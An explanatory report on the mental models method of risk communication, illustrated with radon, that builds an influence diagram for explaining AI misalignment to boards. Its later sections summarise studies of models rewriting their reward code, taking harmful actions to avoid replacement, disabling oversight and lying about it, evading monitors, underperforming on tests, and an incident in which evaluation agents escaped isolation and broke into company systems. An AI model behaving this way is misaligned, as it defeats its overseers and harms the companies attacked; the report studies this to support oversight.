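# The mental models approach to risk communication, and its use for explaining AI misalignment to executives and boards

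## What the mental models approach is and what problem it answers

The mental models approach is a method for working out what to tell people about a hazard so that they can make good decisions about it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed it around 1990. It involves comparing what specialists know about a hazard with what the audience already believes, then writing messages that address the differences that matter to the audience's decisions.

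One of their early cases was radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from the soil into houses and can cause lung cancer. Kara Morgan and Baruch Fischhoff recall in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2023) that people interviewed about radon assumed it was a long-lasting contaminant, like the toxic material at sites in Superfund, the US programme for cleaning up hazardous waste. But radon decays into other substances within days, and most indoor exposure comes from fresh gas rising out of the ground. Owners can therefore solve the problem by keeping that gas from building up, without having to scrub or tear out anything.

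### How one false belief spoils a decision

Bostrom (1994) reported in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management* that 63% of the people interviewed about radon said it causes cancer. Their more specific beliefs were less accurate: 21% named lung cancer, 29% named breast cancer, 38% said that radon contaminates the blood, and 21% thought that it comes from garbage. Half mentioned no way of reducing radon in a house, even when the interviewer prompted them directly. In over 30% of all interviewees, beliefs about contamination appeared to accompany ignorance of radioactive decay. A person who does not know that radon disappears by itself has little reason to think that a house can recover from it.

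A small calculation shows why accurate risk figures would not help such a person. Suppose that an owner is wondering whether to buy a test kit. Let *p* be the probability that the test shows a high level, *H* the value to the owner of the harm that a repair would prevent, *F* the cost of the repair and *T* the cost of the test. To an owner who knows that repairs work, and for whom *H* is larger than *F*, the test is worth

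*p* × (*H* − *F*) − *T*.

With invented figures of 10% for *p*, $10,000 for *H*, $1,000 for *F* and $20 for *T*, that comes to $880. An owner who believes that contamination is permanent expects a repair to prevent nothing and would not pay for one. For that owner the test is worth minus $20, the price of the kit. Now suppose that both owners learn that the true probability is 20%. The value of the test rises to $1,780 for the owner who knows about repairs and stays at minus $20 for the other. No value of *p* changes that result, and an owner who holds the false belief behaves quite reasonably in leaving the kit on the shelf. (The sum leaves out other responses, such as moving house.)

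The interviews establish what people believed. We can plausibly infer that the belief kept people from testing, but the interviews don't establish that it did. Bostrom (1997), in *Risk Perceptions*, gives a parallel case in which people who think spray cans are a main cause of global warming support getting rid of them, which would do little about warming.

### Hazard, risk communication and mental model

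A hazard is a thing or process that can cause harm, such as radon in a house or an AI system that acts against its operators' intentions. Risk is a narrower idea, and formal definitions usually combine the probability of the harm with its size.

Kara Morgan and Fischhoff define risk communication as an exchange of information meant to help people decide well about something that may harm them. Communicators can also have other aims. Bostrom contrasts two editions of the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Citizen's Guide to Radon*. The agency wrote the 1986 edition to help readers understand the problem and decide whether they needed to act, but by 1992 its stated aim was to encourage risk reduction. She calls the 1992 aim advocacy and classes the mental models approach as decision support, where a message succeeds if people can choose effectively according to their own values, and making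 them more worried or more obedient does not count as success.

A mental model is the set of beliefs about how something works that a person uses to predict what it will do. *The Pesticide Risk Beliefs Inventory*, a later paper that borrows the framework, defines it as the concepts a person uses to understand a hazardous process and draw inferences about it. People interpret new information using the model they already have. If two homeowners learn that their radon level is high, the one who thinks of radon as a gas will expect a repair bill, while the one who thinks of it as toxic waste will expect a ruined house. Two kinds of fault in a model can produce the wrong prediction. A gap is something in the specialists' account that is missing from the audience's beliefs, or the reverse; for example, the audience may not know that radon decays. A misconception is a belief that contradicts well-supported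 parts of the specialists' account, such as thinking that contaminated surfaces stay contaminated until someone cleans or renovates them.

### Where the method came from

The original project, based in Carnegie Mellon's Department of Engineering and Public Policy, brought together psychologists (Baruch Fischhoff, Greg Fischer and Emilie Roth), an economist (Lester Lave) and two people with backgrounds in natural science and engineering (Granger Morgan and Indira Nair). Two doctoral students, Cynthia Atman and Ann Bostrom, finished theses on the subject in 1990, according to the references in Granger Morgan's 2017 chapter *Risk Communication*, and a paper on radon followed in 1992. Granger Morgan, Fischhoff, Bostrom and Atman then wrote the standard account, the book *Risk Communication* (2002), which also covers climate change, electromagnetic fields, nuclear power sources in spacecraft and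 HIV. Granger Morgan is not the Kara Morgan of the 2023 article.

*Risk Perception and Communication Unplugged* (Fischhoff, 1995) describes what risk managers had tried before the mental models approach. Fischhoff presents it as a personal history and warns that nobody had documented the field systematically, but it explains well what problem the approach was meant to solve. Risk managers at first believed they only had to get the numbers right. Often that was enough, since many risks attract no attention, but when a risk did become an issue, their earlier silence looked suspicious. They then released the numbers, often in much the form analysts had produced them, and lay readers could make little of them. Next they tried explaining the numbers, but gave so much detail that readers could not tell what mattered.

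One way to stem that flood was to model the decision. Jon Merz did this for carotid endarterectomy, an operation to clear an artery in the neck, and found that only a few of the many possible side effects made any practical difference to a patient's choice. Fischhoff approved of the selectivity but thought it assumed that patients start out knowing nothing and can stop learning once they have mastered a few estimates. Patients often do start out knowing nothing about a medical procedure, he granted, and a few estimates would be enough for someone who has already framed the decision and needs only the figures. But people already had a theory about radon, and Fischhoff pointed out that people sometimes care less about estimates than about how a risky process works.

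### Blaming the audience, and guessing at it

When a message fails, its senders can easily blame the public. In 1987, experts at the Environmental Protection Agency ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. In opinion polls by the Roper organisation, the public put radon at or near the bottom of a list of 25, with hazardous waste sites at the top. A specialist who saw only these rankings might conclude that the public cannot judge risks.

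Kara Morgan and Fischhoff call that way of thinking the "deficit model," which blames failed communication on the public's lack of knowledge and biased judgment and excuses scientists from finding out what people need. They put much of the fault on scientists, who learn to write for peers who share their assumptions about what can go unsaid. For example, medical researchers who praise a vaccine know that it has risks and that its benefits to the population outweigh them, but a parent who hears about the risks only later may feel betrayed.

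The usual alternative to studying the audience is to ask specialists what people ought to hear. In the second chapter of their book, Granger Morgan and colleagues describe communicators who collect experts' opinions, pass the draft around staff or committees for approval, and never try it on the people who will use it. When it fails, they feel they have done their part and blame the readers. Professional communicators may not guess much better. Bostrom recounts a test of a handbook that three leading specialists in risk communication wrote for managers of chemical plants. It contained 14 sample risk comparisons, labelled from "very acceptable" to "very unacceptable". Emilie Roth and colleagues had four diverse groups judge the samples on seven scales, and found no correlation between those judgments and the labels. This was only one test of one handbook, but the handbook's writers were about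 as well placed to guess as anyone.

The mental models approach departs from the deficit model less than the deficit model's critics imply. Researchers who use it still compare what the audience knows with an expert account to find what is missing, but they focus on gaps that affect what the audience can do about the risk. A homeowner does not need to know that lead is among radon's decay products, because that knowledge will not lower the radon in the house. The expert account can also be incomplete. In Kenya, researchers used the approach to study why farmers rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry carcasses. The experts had not known that consumers refused to buy treated birds for fear of the chemical, a gap in their own knowledge that teaching others about bacteria would not have closed.

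### The five steps

The 2002 book takes the work in this order:

1. Expert model. Researchers pool what specialists know that bears on the audience's decision, usually as an influence diagram, a drawing of factors joined by arrows.
2. Interviews. They talk with members of the audience, starting from very open questions, to hear what people believe in their own words.
3. Confirmatory survey. They put the beliefs from the interviews into a structured questionnaire and give it to a larger sample, to learn how common each belief is.
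4. Drafting. They write a message around the gaps and misconceptions that matter most. The earlier steps typically turn up far more of these than a short text can hold, so Granger Morgan and colleagues give the space to facts that would change the judgments or actions of the most people.
5. Evaluation. Specialists check the draft for accuracy, people from the audience read it and show what they make of it, and the writers revise and test again.

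Other accounts divide the same work differently. Bostrom counted four steps in 1994, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff count five but do not treat the survey as a separate step, and *New perspectives for motivating better decisions in older adults* has three.

Researchers need the expert model before the interviews so that they can compare the answers with it. They need the interviews before the survey because a questionnaire can only measure beliefs that its writers have thought of. The radon questionnaire included a question about whether some radon comes from rotting garbage, which a radiation scientist probably would not have thought to ask without the interviews.

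### Misalignment, and the people who must decide about it

Misalignment is a tendency of an AI system to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of its developers, its users or society. For example, a company might use an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks by itself) to handle customer complaints. The company wants satisfied customers, but it tunes the agent to close as many complaints as possible. The agent becomes good at closing complaints, partly by marking them as resolved whenever the customer is slow to reply.

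Two other problems can look like misalignment. If a swindler uses the same agent to write fake refund notices, that is misuse, because the harmful intention belongs to a person. An ordinary error occurs when the agent attempts the right task but misreads the refund policy and quotes the wrong deadline. The difference matters for what a company does next, because a more capable system will probably misread fewer policies, but if it has the wrong aim, it may only get better at pursuing it. A company cannot always tell from a single incident which problem it has.

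The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a government-commissioned survey of the evidence, draws similar distinctions. It separates malicious use from malfunctions, and among malfunctions it separates reliability challenges from loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Misalignment can contribute to loss of control, but it isn't the same thing. The company in the example has not lost control of its agent, because it can switch the agent off at any time.

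Executives, who manage a company from day to day, and directors, who sit on the board that oversees them, make many of the decisions about such systems. They choose which tasks to give an AI agent, what it is allowed to access, how much to spend on testing and monitoring, and whether to hold back a product. The law leaves them wide discretion. Bengio and colleagues found in February 2026 that most initiatives for managing AI risks were still voluntary, with only a few jurisdictions starting to turn some practices into legal requirements. But most executives and directors are not AI specialists, so they rely on explanations from others, which they have little time to hear.

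One false belief could do the same damage here as in the radon case. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models increasingly distinguish test settings from real use, so tests before release can miss dangerous capabilities. A director who takes a passed test as proof of safe behaviour may see no reason to pay for monitoring after release, even with an accurate estimate of how often AI systems misbehave in general. The point of the mental models approach is to find out whether directors believe this by asking them.

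The comparison with homeowners has limits, because a homeowner decides alone or with family about a risk to the household, while a board decides as a group, partly on behalf of other people, with advisers in the room and money at stake. There is some precedent for using the method with busy professionals. *How Dutch orthopedic healthcare professionals perceive antibiotic resistance* adapted the method's first three steps, using questionnaires instead of interviews because participants had so little time. But no published study appears to have taken executives or directors through all five steps on AI misalignment. It remains open whether messages made by this method help people understand and decide better than ordinary messages do, and whether a procedure developed on subjects like household radon can work for the people who run companies, on a hazard about which specialists are still divided.

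## How the expert model of a hazard is built

No single expert needs to know everything in an expert model, as Granger Morgan and colleagues point out in *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk*, the third chapter of their 2002 book. For radon, a geologist may know which soils give off the gas, a building engineer how it gets through a floor, and a doctor what it does to the lungs.

### Starting from the decision

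Building the model starts with the audience's options. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff advise researchers to ask the audience about their goals and choices, then ask scientists what they know that is relevant, and go back and forth between the two groups. The audience usually can't list every option, so specialists in reducing the risk have to add the rest. Half of the people in the radon interviews, for example, could think of no way to reduce radon in a house, so they would never have listed a repair as something to decide about. Once the team has settled which decisions the message will inform, it uses them to choose what else goes into the model.

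The expert model therefore leaves out most of the science. An expert on indoor radon knows far more than a homeowner needs, and much of it is too detailed or irrelevant to the homeowner's choice. A practical test is whether learning a fact could change what the person chooses or how well they can predict the result. For example, a homeowner needs to know whether the foundation has cracks, but not how uranium came to be in the local granite.

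One hazard can need several expert models because people face different decisions about it. With radon, for example, a tenant cannot install a fan under the floor but can ask the landlord for a test, and a builder has to choose a foundation before there is any indoor air to measure. The kind of decision also affects how full the model must be. People waiting to hear whether to evacuate before a hurricane mostly need a clear signal, while people who have to come up with their own options need to understand how the process works.

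### What nodes and arrows mean

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to summarise uncertain decisions in a form that both experts and decision makers could use. *Creating an Expert Model of the Risk* credits work by Howard and Matheson in 1981 and by Shachter in 1988.

The factors in the diagram are its nodes. A chance node is a factor the decision maker does not choose and may not know, such as the amount of radium in the soil. A decision node is a choice the decision maker can make, such as whether to buy a test kit. The outcome node is what the decision maker ultimately cares about. To calculate the best choice, analysts give each possible outcome a value that reflects both money and health.

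An arrow into a chance or outcome node means that knowing the factor at the tail should change what one expects of the factor at the head. Kara Morgan and Fischhoff give the example of age and severe COVID-19. An arrow into a decision node means that the decision maker will know the factor at the tail when choosing.

Neither kind of arrow has to stand for a cause. Suppose a homeowner learns that the house next door tested high for radon. She should now expect more radon in her own house because both houses sit on the same soil, even though no gas passes between them. A diagram with a node for the soil shows this connection with an arrow from the soil to each house. Without that node, the diagram needs an arrow between the houses.

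Expectations can also run from effect to cause. Take a neighbourhood where 10% of houses have a high radon level, and a test that reads high in 90% of those houses and in 5% of the others (all invented figures). A high reading then raises the probability that the house has a high level from 10% to

(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 67%.

Analysts normally draw the arrow from the radon to the test reading, because experts find it easier to judge how a test responds to radon than to infer the radon level from a reading. They could reverse the arrow and recalculate the probabilities, even though the reading does not cause the radon.

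A missing arrow is in one respect a stronger claim than an arrow. An arrow allows for a direct dependence between two factors, which may turn out to be weak. A missing arrow rules one out. In mathematical terms, once the decision maker's choices are fixed, the probability of any combination of values *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the remaining nodes is

*P*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *P*(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × *P*(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ),

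where the parents of a node are the nodes with arrows pointing into it. For this to work, nobody may be able to follow the arrows round in a loop and arrive back at the same node.

### A small radon diagram

A simplified diagram for a homeowner might have ten nodes.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come in from |
|---|---|---|
| Radium in the soil | Chance | None |
| Cracks in the foundation | Chance | None |
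| Ventilation | Chance | None |
| Radon concentration before any repair | Chance | Radium, cracks, ventilation |
| Testing | Decision | None |
| Test reading | Chance | Testing, radon concentration |
| Repair | Decision | Test reading |
| Time spent at home | Chance | None |
| Smoking | Chance | None |
| Lung cancer | Outcome | Radon concentration, repair, time at home, smoking |

One path runs from the soil through the test reading and the repair decision to the owner's lungs. Radium in the soil decays into radon gas, which rises through cracks in the foundation and builds up indoors. If the owner tests, the kit gives a reading that depends on the concentration. The owner then decides whether to make a repair, such as installing a fan that draws the gas out from under the floor, knowing the reading but not the true concentration. A repair reduces the radon the household breathes afterward,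 which lowers the chance of lung cancer. The concentration node must represent the level before any repair, because otherwise the arrows would form a loop from concentration to reading to repair and back to concentration.

The diagram has no arrow from the soil directly to lung cancer. Omitting it is a claim that once the owner knows the indoor concentration, knowing more about the soil would not change the forecast. For an owner who tests and repairs, eight factors are left. If each had only two possible values, a full table of their combinations would need 255 probabilities, and the diagram reduces that to 23. A mental models project often doesn't need these numbers, but the missing arrows still matter because each one is a claim that an expert can dispute.

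People who thought radon was a lasting contaminant saw no way for a repair to help, so their mental models had no arrow from repair to lung cancer. Knowing that radon decays within days would have corrected them, but the expert model has no node for this fact, because nodes stand for things that vary and radon decays equally fast in every house. Researchers therefore need to keep notes on why each arrow is there, or they may lose the fact that is most important to include in the message.

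The diagram shows that smoking and radon both affect lung cancer, but not that a given level of radon is much more dangerous to a smoker. A homeowner who smokes could also reduce the risk by quitting, so a team writing for smokers might turn the smoking node into a decision.

### From experts' answers to a stable draft

An interviewer can turn an expert's knowledge into a diagram by starting at the outcome and working backwards. The interviewer asks what the expert would want to know to predict whether someone in a particular house will get lung cancer. Each answer becomes a node, and the interviewer asks the same question about that node. To check an arrow, the interviewer asks whether the factor at its start would still change the prediction if the expert already knew the factors in between. If it would not, the interviewer removes the arrow.

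Experts will be more confident in some arrows than in others. *Developing shared qualitative models for complex systems* describes a way to record this. Each participant drew a diagram alone, rated the strength of every arrow's influence from 1 to 5, and rated their confidence that the relationship existed from low to high. They also listed published research that supported it. Arrows with low confidence showed where knowledge was lacking. It helps to keep the two ratings separate, because an expert may doubt that an influence exists but believe it is strong if it does.

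Other specialists then review the draft. Many of them will never have set out their field in this form. Granger Morgan and colleagues call creating an expert model "a complex, creative act" that forces experts to think systematically about how their subject fits together, so early drafts can change a lot. The team can treat the draft as stable when new reviewers still improve the wording but no longer add or remove anything relevant to the decision. A stable draft can still be wrong if the reviewers all miss the same thing.

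### One drafter, a group or separate diagrams

The easiest way to build the model is to have one person draft it and others check it. *Expert and Lay Mental Models of Ecosystems* (Lazo, Kinnell and colleagues, 1999) reports that a single physicist drew the original diagram of radon in a house with a crawl space, and that several other experts agreed with it. This method suits subjects on which specialists largely agree. The risk is that reviewers adopt the drafter's view of the subject, and they will probably find it easier to correct a node in the diagram than to notice a missing one.

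A meeting brings in more kinds of knowledge. *Communicating Uncertainty* (Issues in Science and Technology) describes one that the epidemiologist Larry Brilliant convened in autumn 2005, when avian flu seemed about to become a pandemic. He invited public health experts to assess the threat and technology experts to assess ways of keeping society going. A decision model needs both, because experts on a hazard are not always experts on what to do about it. The organisers surveyed participants' beliefs beforehand, including how likely they thought the virus was to spread efficiently between humans within three years. Collecting answers before a meeting records what people think before a confident or senior member can sway the group.

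Researchers can also draw a separate diagram with each expert and merge the results. This takes more time, and they must then decide what to keep when the diagrams differ.

Lazo and colleagues used both a focus group and separate diagrams to model how experts understand ecosystems. They had prepared for disagreement, because early inquiries suggested that experts did not agree even on how to talk about ecosystems. They began with a focus group of five professors, whose fields included aquatic and wetland ecology, forestry and watershed management. When the professors were asked what an ecosystem is, their answers varied in scale from the surroundings of a worm to the range of a migratory duck, which can span three parts of the Americas. The group then drew a diagram of an ecosystem's components.

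The researchers wrote each term from that diagram on a card and met six university ecologists one at a time. Each ecologist arranged the cards, added or removed some, and then drew and described the connections. The cards could have steered the ecologists toward the group's ideas, so in the last interview the researchers handed over blank cards and let the expert supply the terms. The results were similar, which is reassuring, although the researchers made this check with only one expert.

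The group's diagram showed the parts of an ecosystem and their basic arrangement. The individual interviews went deeper and brought out processes, such as evolution and the cycling of nutrients and energy. Several of the ecologists' accounts implied that the right description of an ecosystem depends on the process in question.

To merge the six diagrams, the researchers kept every concept that appeared in at least half of them. They left out the focus group's diagram because the group's members might have influenced one another. They had found no recommended cutoff in the literature, but most concepts fell well above or well below 50%, so a somewhat different threshold would probably have given much the same model. The merged model was a hierarchy with a living side, which ran from communities through species and populations down to single organisms, and a non-living side, which covered air,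 water and geology.

Even with a robust threshold, the rule can exclude correct knowledge that matters to the decision. With six experts, a concept needs three votes, so anything that only two of them know about is left out. Processes were left out because they take so many forms that the researchers chose to concentrate on components for the time being. In their conclusions, the researchers wrote that it might be crucial to represent processes more explicitly. The final model was easier to agree on than the ecologists' own accounts, but it left out much of what those accounts had added.

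The ecosystem model also wasn't built around a decision. Lazo and colleagues say that at that stage they were more interested in how far experts agreed than in finding points where someone could control a risk. They drew a concept map, in which arrows link ideas by short statements such as "contains" or "depends on," and none of the ideas is a choice. They then interviewed 32 residents of central Pennsylvania and found that people knew less detail than the experts but held no specific false beliefs that conflicted with the expert model, whereas the radon interviews had revealed many. People may have fewer firm beliefs about ecosystems. The questions may also have made mistakes less likely, because they were mainly about parts and how to group them, and few people are wrong about basic facts such as whether an ecosystem contains water. Interviews based on a model of how a river responds to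 logging, written for someone who votes on logging permits, might have revealed more mistakes.

Pooling experts' views deserves more effort when the experts disagree more. For the effects of climate change on ecosystems, which are more complex and less settled than indoor radon, Granger Morgan planned an intensive survey of a few leading ecologists. A single drafter or a majority rule would also suit AI misalignment poorly, because its specialists disagree about more than details.

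### Does the method privilege experts?

Researchers judge interviewees' beliefs against the expert model. They may score a belief as irrelevant if it involves a factor that the model does not contain, and as a misconception if it contradicts the model. Critics can reasonably ask why the experts' diagram should be the standard, given that experts make mistakes and have interests of their own.

Bostrom describes several weaknesses in expert judgment that support the critics. Experts sometimes rely on too little data, see patterns in random events, or interpret ambiguous evidence to fit what they already believe. They can be overconfident. They may leave out human error, or failures in which a single cause disables several safeguards together. Some disagreements are about values. An expert who counts only cancers, or only deaths, will rank risks differently from one who also counts infertility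 or illness. That choice determines which outcomes appear as nodes in an influence diagram, and a layperson who worries about an outcome the diagram omits will seem to misunderstand the hazard.

The researchers' choice of experts also matters. In a survey by Richard Barke and Hank Jenkins-Smith that Bostrom cites, life scientists saw more risk in nuclear power and radioactive waste than scientists in other fields did, and university scientists saw more risk than those who worked as business consultants. The scientists only rated risks and did not draw diagrams, but people who differ that much about a danger might well differ about which factors should be nodes in the diagram.

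The method lets researchers correct the expert model using what they learn from the interviews. If people mention a relevant factor that the experts missed, Kara Morgan and Fischhoff recommend that researchers add it and, where necessary, bring in scientists from the missing field. In their best example, the Kenyan study of the poultry dip, the experts had not known that buyers feared the chemical.

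This illustrative sketch, which may differ from the researchers' own diagram, shows how one missing branch can change the way a farmer's refusal to use the dip is understood. In the experts' version, the decision to use the dip affects the bacteria on the carcass, and the bacteria affect how many consumers fall ill. A farmer who refuses the dip then seems not to understand bacteria. The corrected version adds a second path, from the dip to buyers' fear of the chemical, then to sales and the farmer's income. The experts' version left out that income, and once it is included, refusing the dip is a sensible choice for someone who lives by selling chickens.

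The buyers' fear belongs in the diagram because a farmer has to take it into account, whether or not the chemical is dangerous. A toxicologist might need to join the team to determine whether residue from the dip can harm anyone. If the residue is harmless, it may be worth explaining that to buyers; otherwise, the dip itself needs changing. The article describes the case only briefly and does not report whether anyone acted on the discovery, so the case is evidence that interviews can expose an expert error, but not that fixing the error led to safer food.

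Revising the expert model works well for omissions that the audience can see. Farmers, for example, deal with buyers every week, and machine operators often know about human errors that engineers leave out. Revision helps much less when experts and audience share a mistake, or when a failure is so rare that nobody present has experienced it. Researchers can add anything new that people mention, but when people contradict the experts, the researchers still have to judge who is right, usually with the experts' help.

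Some deference to experts is hard to avoid. Bostrom notes that specialists often predict risky processes much more reliably than uninformed people do, and that most of us are glad to leave nuclear engineering to nuclear engineers. But researchers can defer more where the evidence is stronger. If they have recorded how well supported each arrow in the expert model is, they can call a belief a "misconception" only when it contradicts a well-supported arrow, and check the arrow when a belief contradicts a doubtful one.

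## What an expert model of AI misalignment would contain

An expert model starts from the audience's options, which for AI misalignment depend on whether a company makes AI systems or uses them. A few companies develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Many more deploy those models in their products or for internal work. A bank that deploys a frontier model cannot change how the model was trained, but it can decide whether an agent built on that model may move money.

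### The decisions companies face

| Decision | Company that develops frontier models | Company that deploys them |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Continue, pause, or change what the training rewards | None, except by changing supplier |
| Release or adoption | Release, delay, or offer the model only to selected customers | Adopt, wait, or adopt for some tasks |
| Access | What agents may reach inside the company during training and tests, and what customers may connect them to | Which files, accounts and payments agents may use, and which actions need a person's approval |
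| Outside testing | Whether to commission it, and what the testers may see and publish | Whether to ask the supplier for results or pay for a test in the company's own setting |
| Monitoring | How closely to watch agents before and after release | How closely to watch agents at work |

Well before release, developers have to decide what agents can access, because agents already run on the company's own computers during training and tests. Delaying a product does not reduce the harm an agent could do there.

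Deployers make choices with less information than developers. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers know what data went into a model, what safety problems came up and how it performed on internal tests, but much of this stays private. A deployer may have to find out for itself how an agent behaves, for example by testing it in a sandbox (a closed-off environment) before giving it real work.

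On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord on "super intelligence" that bears on the decision about outside testing. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary and has no legal force. Trump said he would name someone to oversee it, and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to head a "Super Intelligence Force", as Gizmodo reported in *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). It is too early to tell how much the companies will let their auditors see. Board committees at these companies still have to choose whether an auditor can run new tests or only read the company's own test results, and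 an auditor who can run new tests will learn much more.

### A diagram with twelve nodes

The diagram in this table is original to this report, and no panel of specialists has reviewed it. Its nodes and arrows mean the same as in the radon diagram.

| Node | Kind | Arrows come in from |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Chance | None |
| Training signal | Developer's decision | Competitive pressure |
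| Capability | Chance | Training signal (well supported) |
| Learned tendencies | Chance | Training signal (well supported), capability (disputed) |
| Recognition of being tested | Chance | Capability (disputed) |
| Test results | Chance | Capability (well supported), learned tendencies (well supported), recognition of being tested (thin) |
| Access and permissions | Decision for both kinds of company | Competitive pressure, test results |
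| Monitoring | Decision for both kinds of company | Competitive pressure, test results |
| Harmful action | Chance | Capability (well supported), access and permissions (well supported), learned tendencies (thin) |
| Detection | Chance | Harmful action (well supported), monitoring (well supported), capability (thin) |
| Recovery | Chance | Detection (well supported), capability (disputed) |
| Loss | Outcome | Harmful action (well supported), recovery (well supported) |

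"Thin" means the evidence mostly points one way but comes from a few studies or from artificial settings. "Disputed" means studies conflict or specialists disagree. Arrows into decisions have no grade, because they only record what the company knows.

The release decision is part of access and permissions, since an unreleased model has no access to the outside world. The diagram covers one round of training and use. If a company decides to continue training after seeing the test results, that starts a new round, because putting both rounds in one diagram would create a loop from the tests back to the training signal. For a deployer, the training signal is a chance node, because someone else chose it.

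The grades rest mainly on Bengio and colleagues' report of February 2026 and on a review published in October. The review, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026), covers 19 studies from 2024 and 2025 on eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, such as strategic deception. Three of its authors independently judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. Six of the eight properties were rated "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and does not mean that the probability is low.

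### How training shapes a system

The training signal is the feedback that a developer uses to adjust a model, such as a reward for each answer that people like. It affects the model's capability, and Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from refining a model after its initial training.

The training signal also shapes a system's tendencies, sometimes in ways nobody intended. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right, without making them right more often. That feedback rewarded the wrong thing, but a system can also learn the wrong lesson from a correct signal. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Checking answers more carefully might fix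 the first fault but not the second, which requires more varied training.

A model's tendency to cheat can spread to new situations. Uuk and colleagues discuss a 2024 experiment by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models went on to rewrite the code that calculated their own reward, although nobody had trained them to do that. This happened in fewer than 1% of trials, but further training against cheating did not eliminate it. Developers would not normally train a model on such a series of tasks, so the experiment gives little indication of how often cheating would spread in ordinary training.

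The arrow from capability to tendencies is more controversial. Bengio and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable systems are more likely to find and exploit behaviour that the feedback rewards by mistake. If that holds, each new model needs more careful feedback than the last. Some specialists also expect very capable systems to resist being switched off, however they are trained. Others think that AI systems will have only the drives that people build into them.

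### What tests can reveal

Test results depend on what a system can do and how it tends to behave, but sometimes only weakly on the latter. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers adjusted language models to sound warm. The adjusted models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

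Test results could be even less informative if models recognize that they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues write that models now regularly identify test prompts as tests. Uuk and colleagues rated situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge of itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", with three studies for it and three against. The strongest of the six, by Phuong and colleagues (2025), found that models failed at tasks designed to measure it. The rating was the most sensitive to how strictly the reviewers scored. Strict scoring lowered it to "highly implausible", and generous scoring could have raised it to "weakly plausible".

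The two reviews disagree less than these labels suggest. Situational awareness is a broad property, and a model might recognise a published test only because the test was in its training data. Uuk and colleagues see that possibility as a reason to doubt that the model has any self-knowledge. The distinction hardly matters to a board, because a model that recognises a test from memory can still produce misleading results. The review by Uuk and colleagues also covers only models available up to mid-2025.

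It is unclear whether recognition changes the results. In some experiments, models scored lower than usual when researchers told them that high scores would lead to restrictions on their use. But Uuk and colleagues gave both of the studies they assessed on deliberate underperformance their lowest rating, "speculative", because one may not have measured what it claimed to and the other was too far removed from real conditions.

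The diagram has no arrow from test results to harmful action because passing a test does not make a system safer, just as a low reading does not remove radon from a house. A test result reduces harm only if the company uses it to decide what the system may do and how closely to watch it. A director who takes a pass as proof of safe behaviour is in effect assuming that the arrow exists.

### From tendencies to loss

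A harmful action requires the tendency, the ability, and the opportunity to do it. Ability and opportunity are easier to establish than tendency. A customer service chatbot with no access to new servers cannot copy itself to them, whatever its tendencies. Bengio and colleagues break opportunity down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do. Executives can control all of these without knowing what goes on inside the model.

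The evidence that learned tendencies lead to harm outside the laboratory is weaker. Lynch and colleagues (2025) tested 16 major models in staged crises, including threats of shutdown, and some took harmful actions to avoid being replaced. But in these scenarios a model could preserve its goal only by acting harmfully, so the models may just have been solving the problem they were given. None of the 19 studies in the October review scored well on whether its findings would hold in real use. Uuk and colleagues suspect that this may be impossible to fix for the most dangerous properties, because responsible researchers cannot let a system do serious damage to see whether it would.

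Competitive pressure influences the company's choices. Bengio and colleagues note that developers that delay a release for more testing risk losing market share to less cautious rivals, and that pressure to deploy can also lead companies to spend less on safeguards. The diagram includes only the loss from harm, so a company would need to add a second outcome node for the cost of delay to calculate its best choice.

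Detecting misalignment depends on whether anyone is looking for it, and perhaps also on how capable the system is. In laboratory tests, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Training a model against such behaviour can backfire, because the model may learn to evade monitoring while continuing the behaviour.

Early detection makes recovery easier. Researchers disagree about whether a capable system could prevent recovery, for instance by copying itself beyond the company's reach. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence "speculative" because they found one study that suggested models were approaching this ability (Pan and colleagues, 2025) and another that found they fell short (Black and colleagues, 2025). The final arrows, which lead to loss, hold almost by definition.

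### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was running cybersecurity evaluations of several of its models. Agents that should have been isolated from the internet escaped that isolation and broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) published a first account on 21 July. On 26 August, OpenAI released a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI systems, released an outside investigation.

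The incident is relevant to nearly every node in the diagram. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company traced the behaviour to its research environment more than two months before the break-in, and concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security. The plan of action in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* includes work on pretraining and on reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards. That plan is consistent with an arrow from training signal to learned tendencies, but it does not show which part of the training taught the agents to behave this way.

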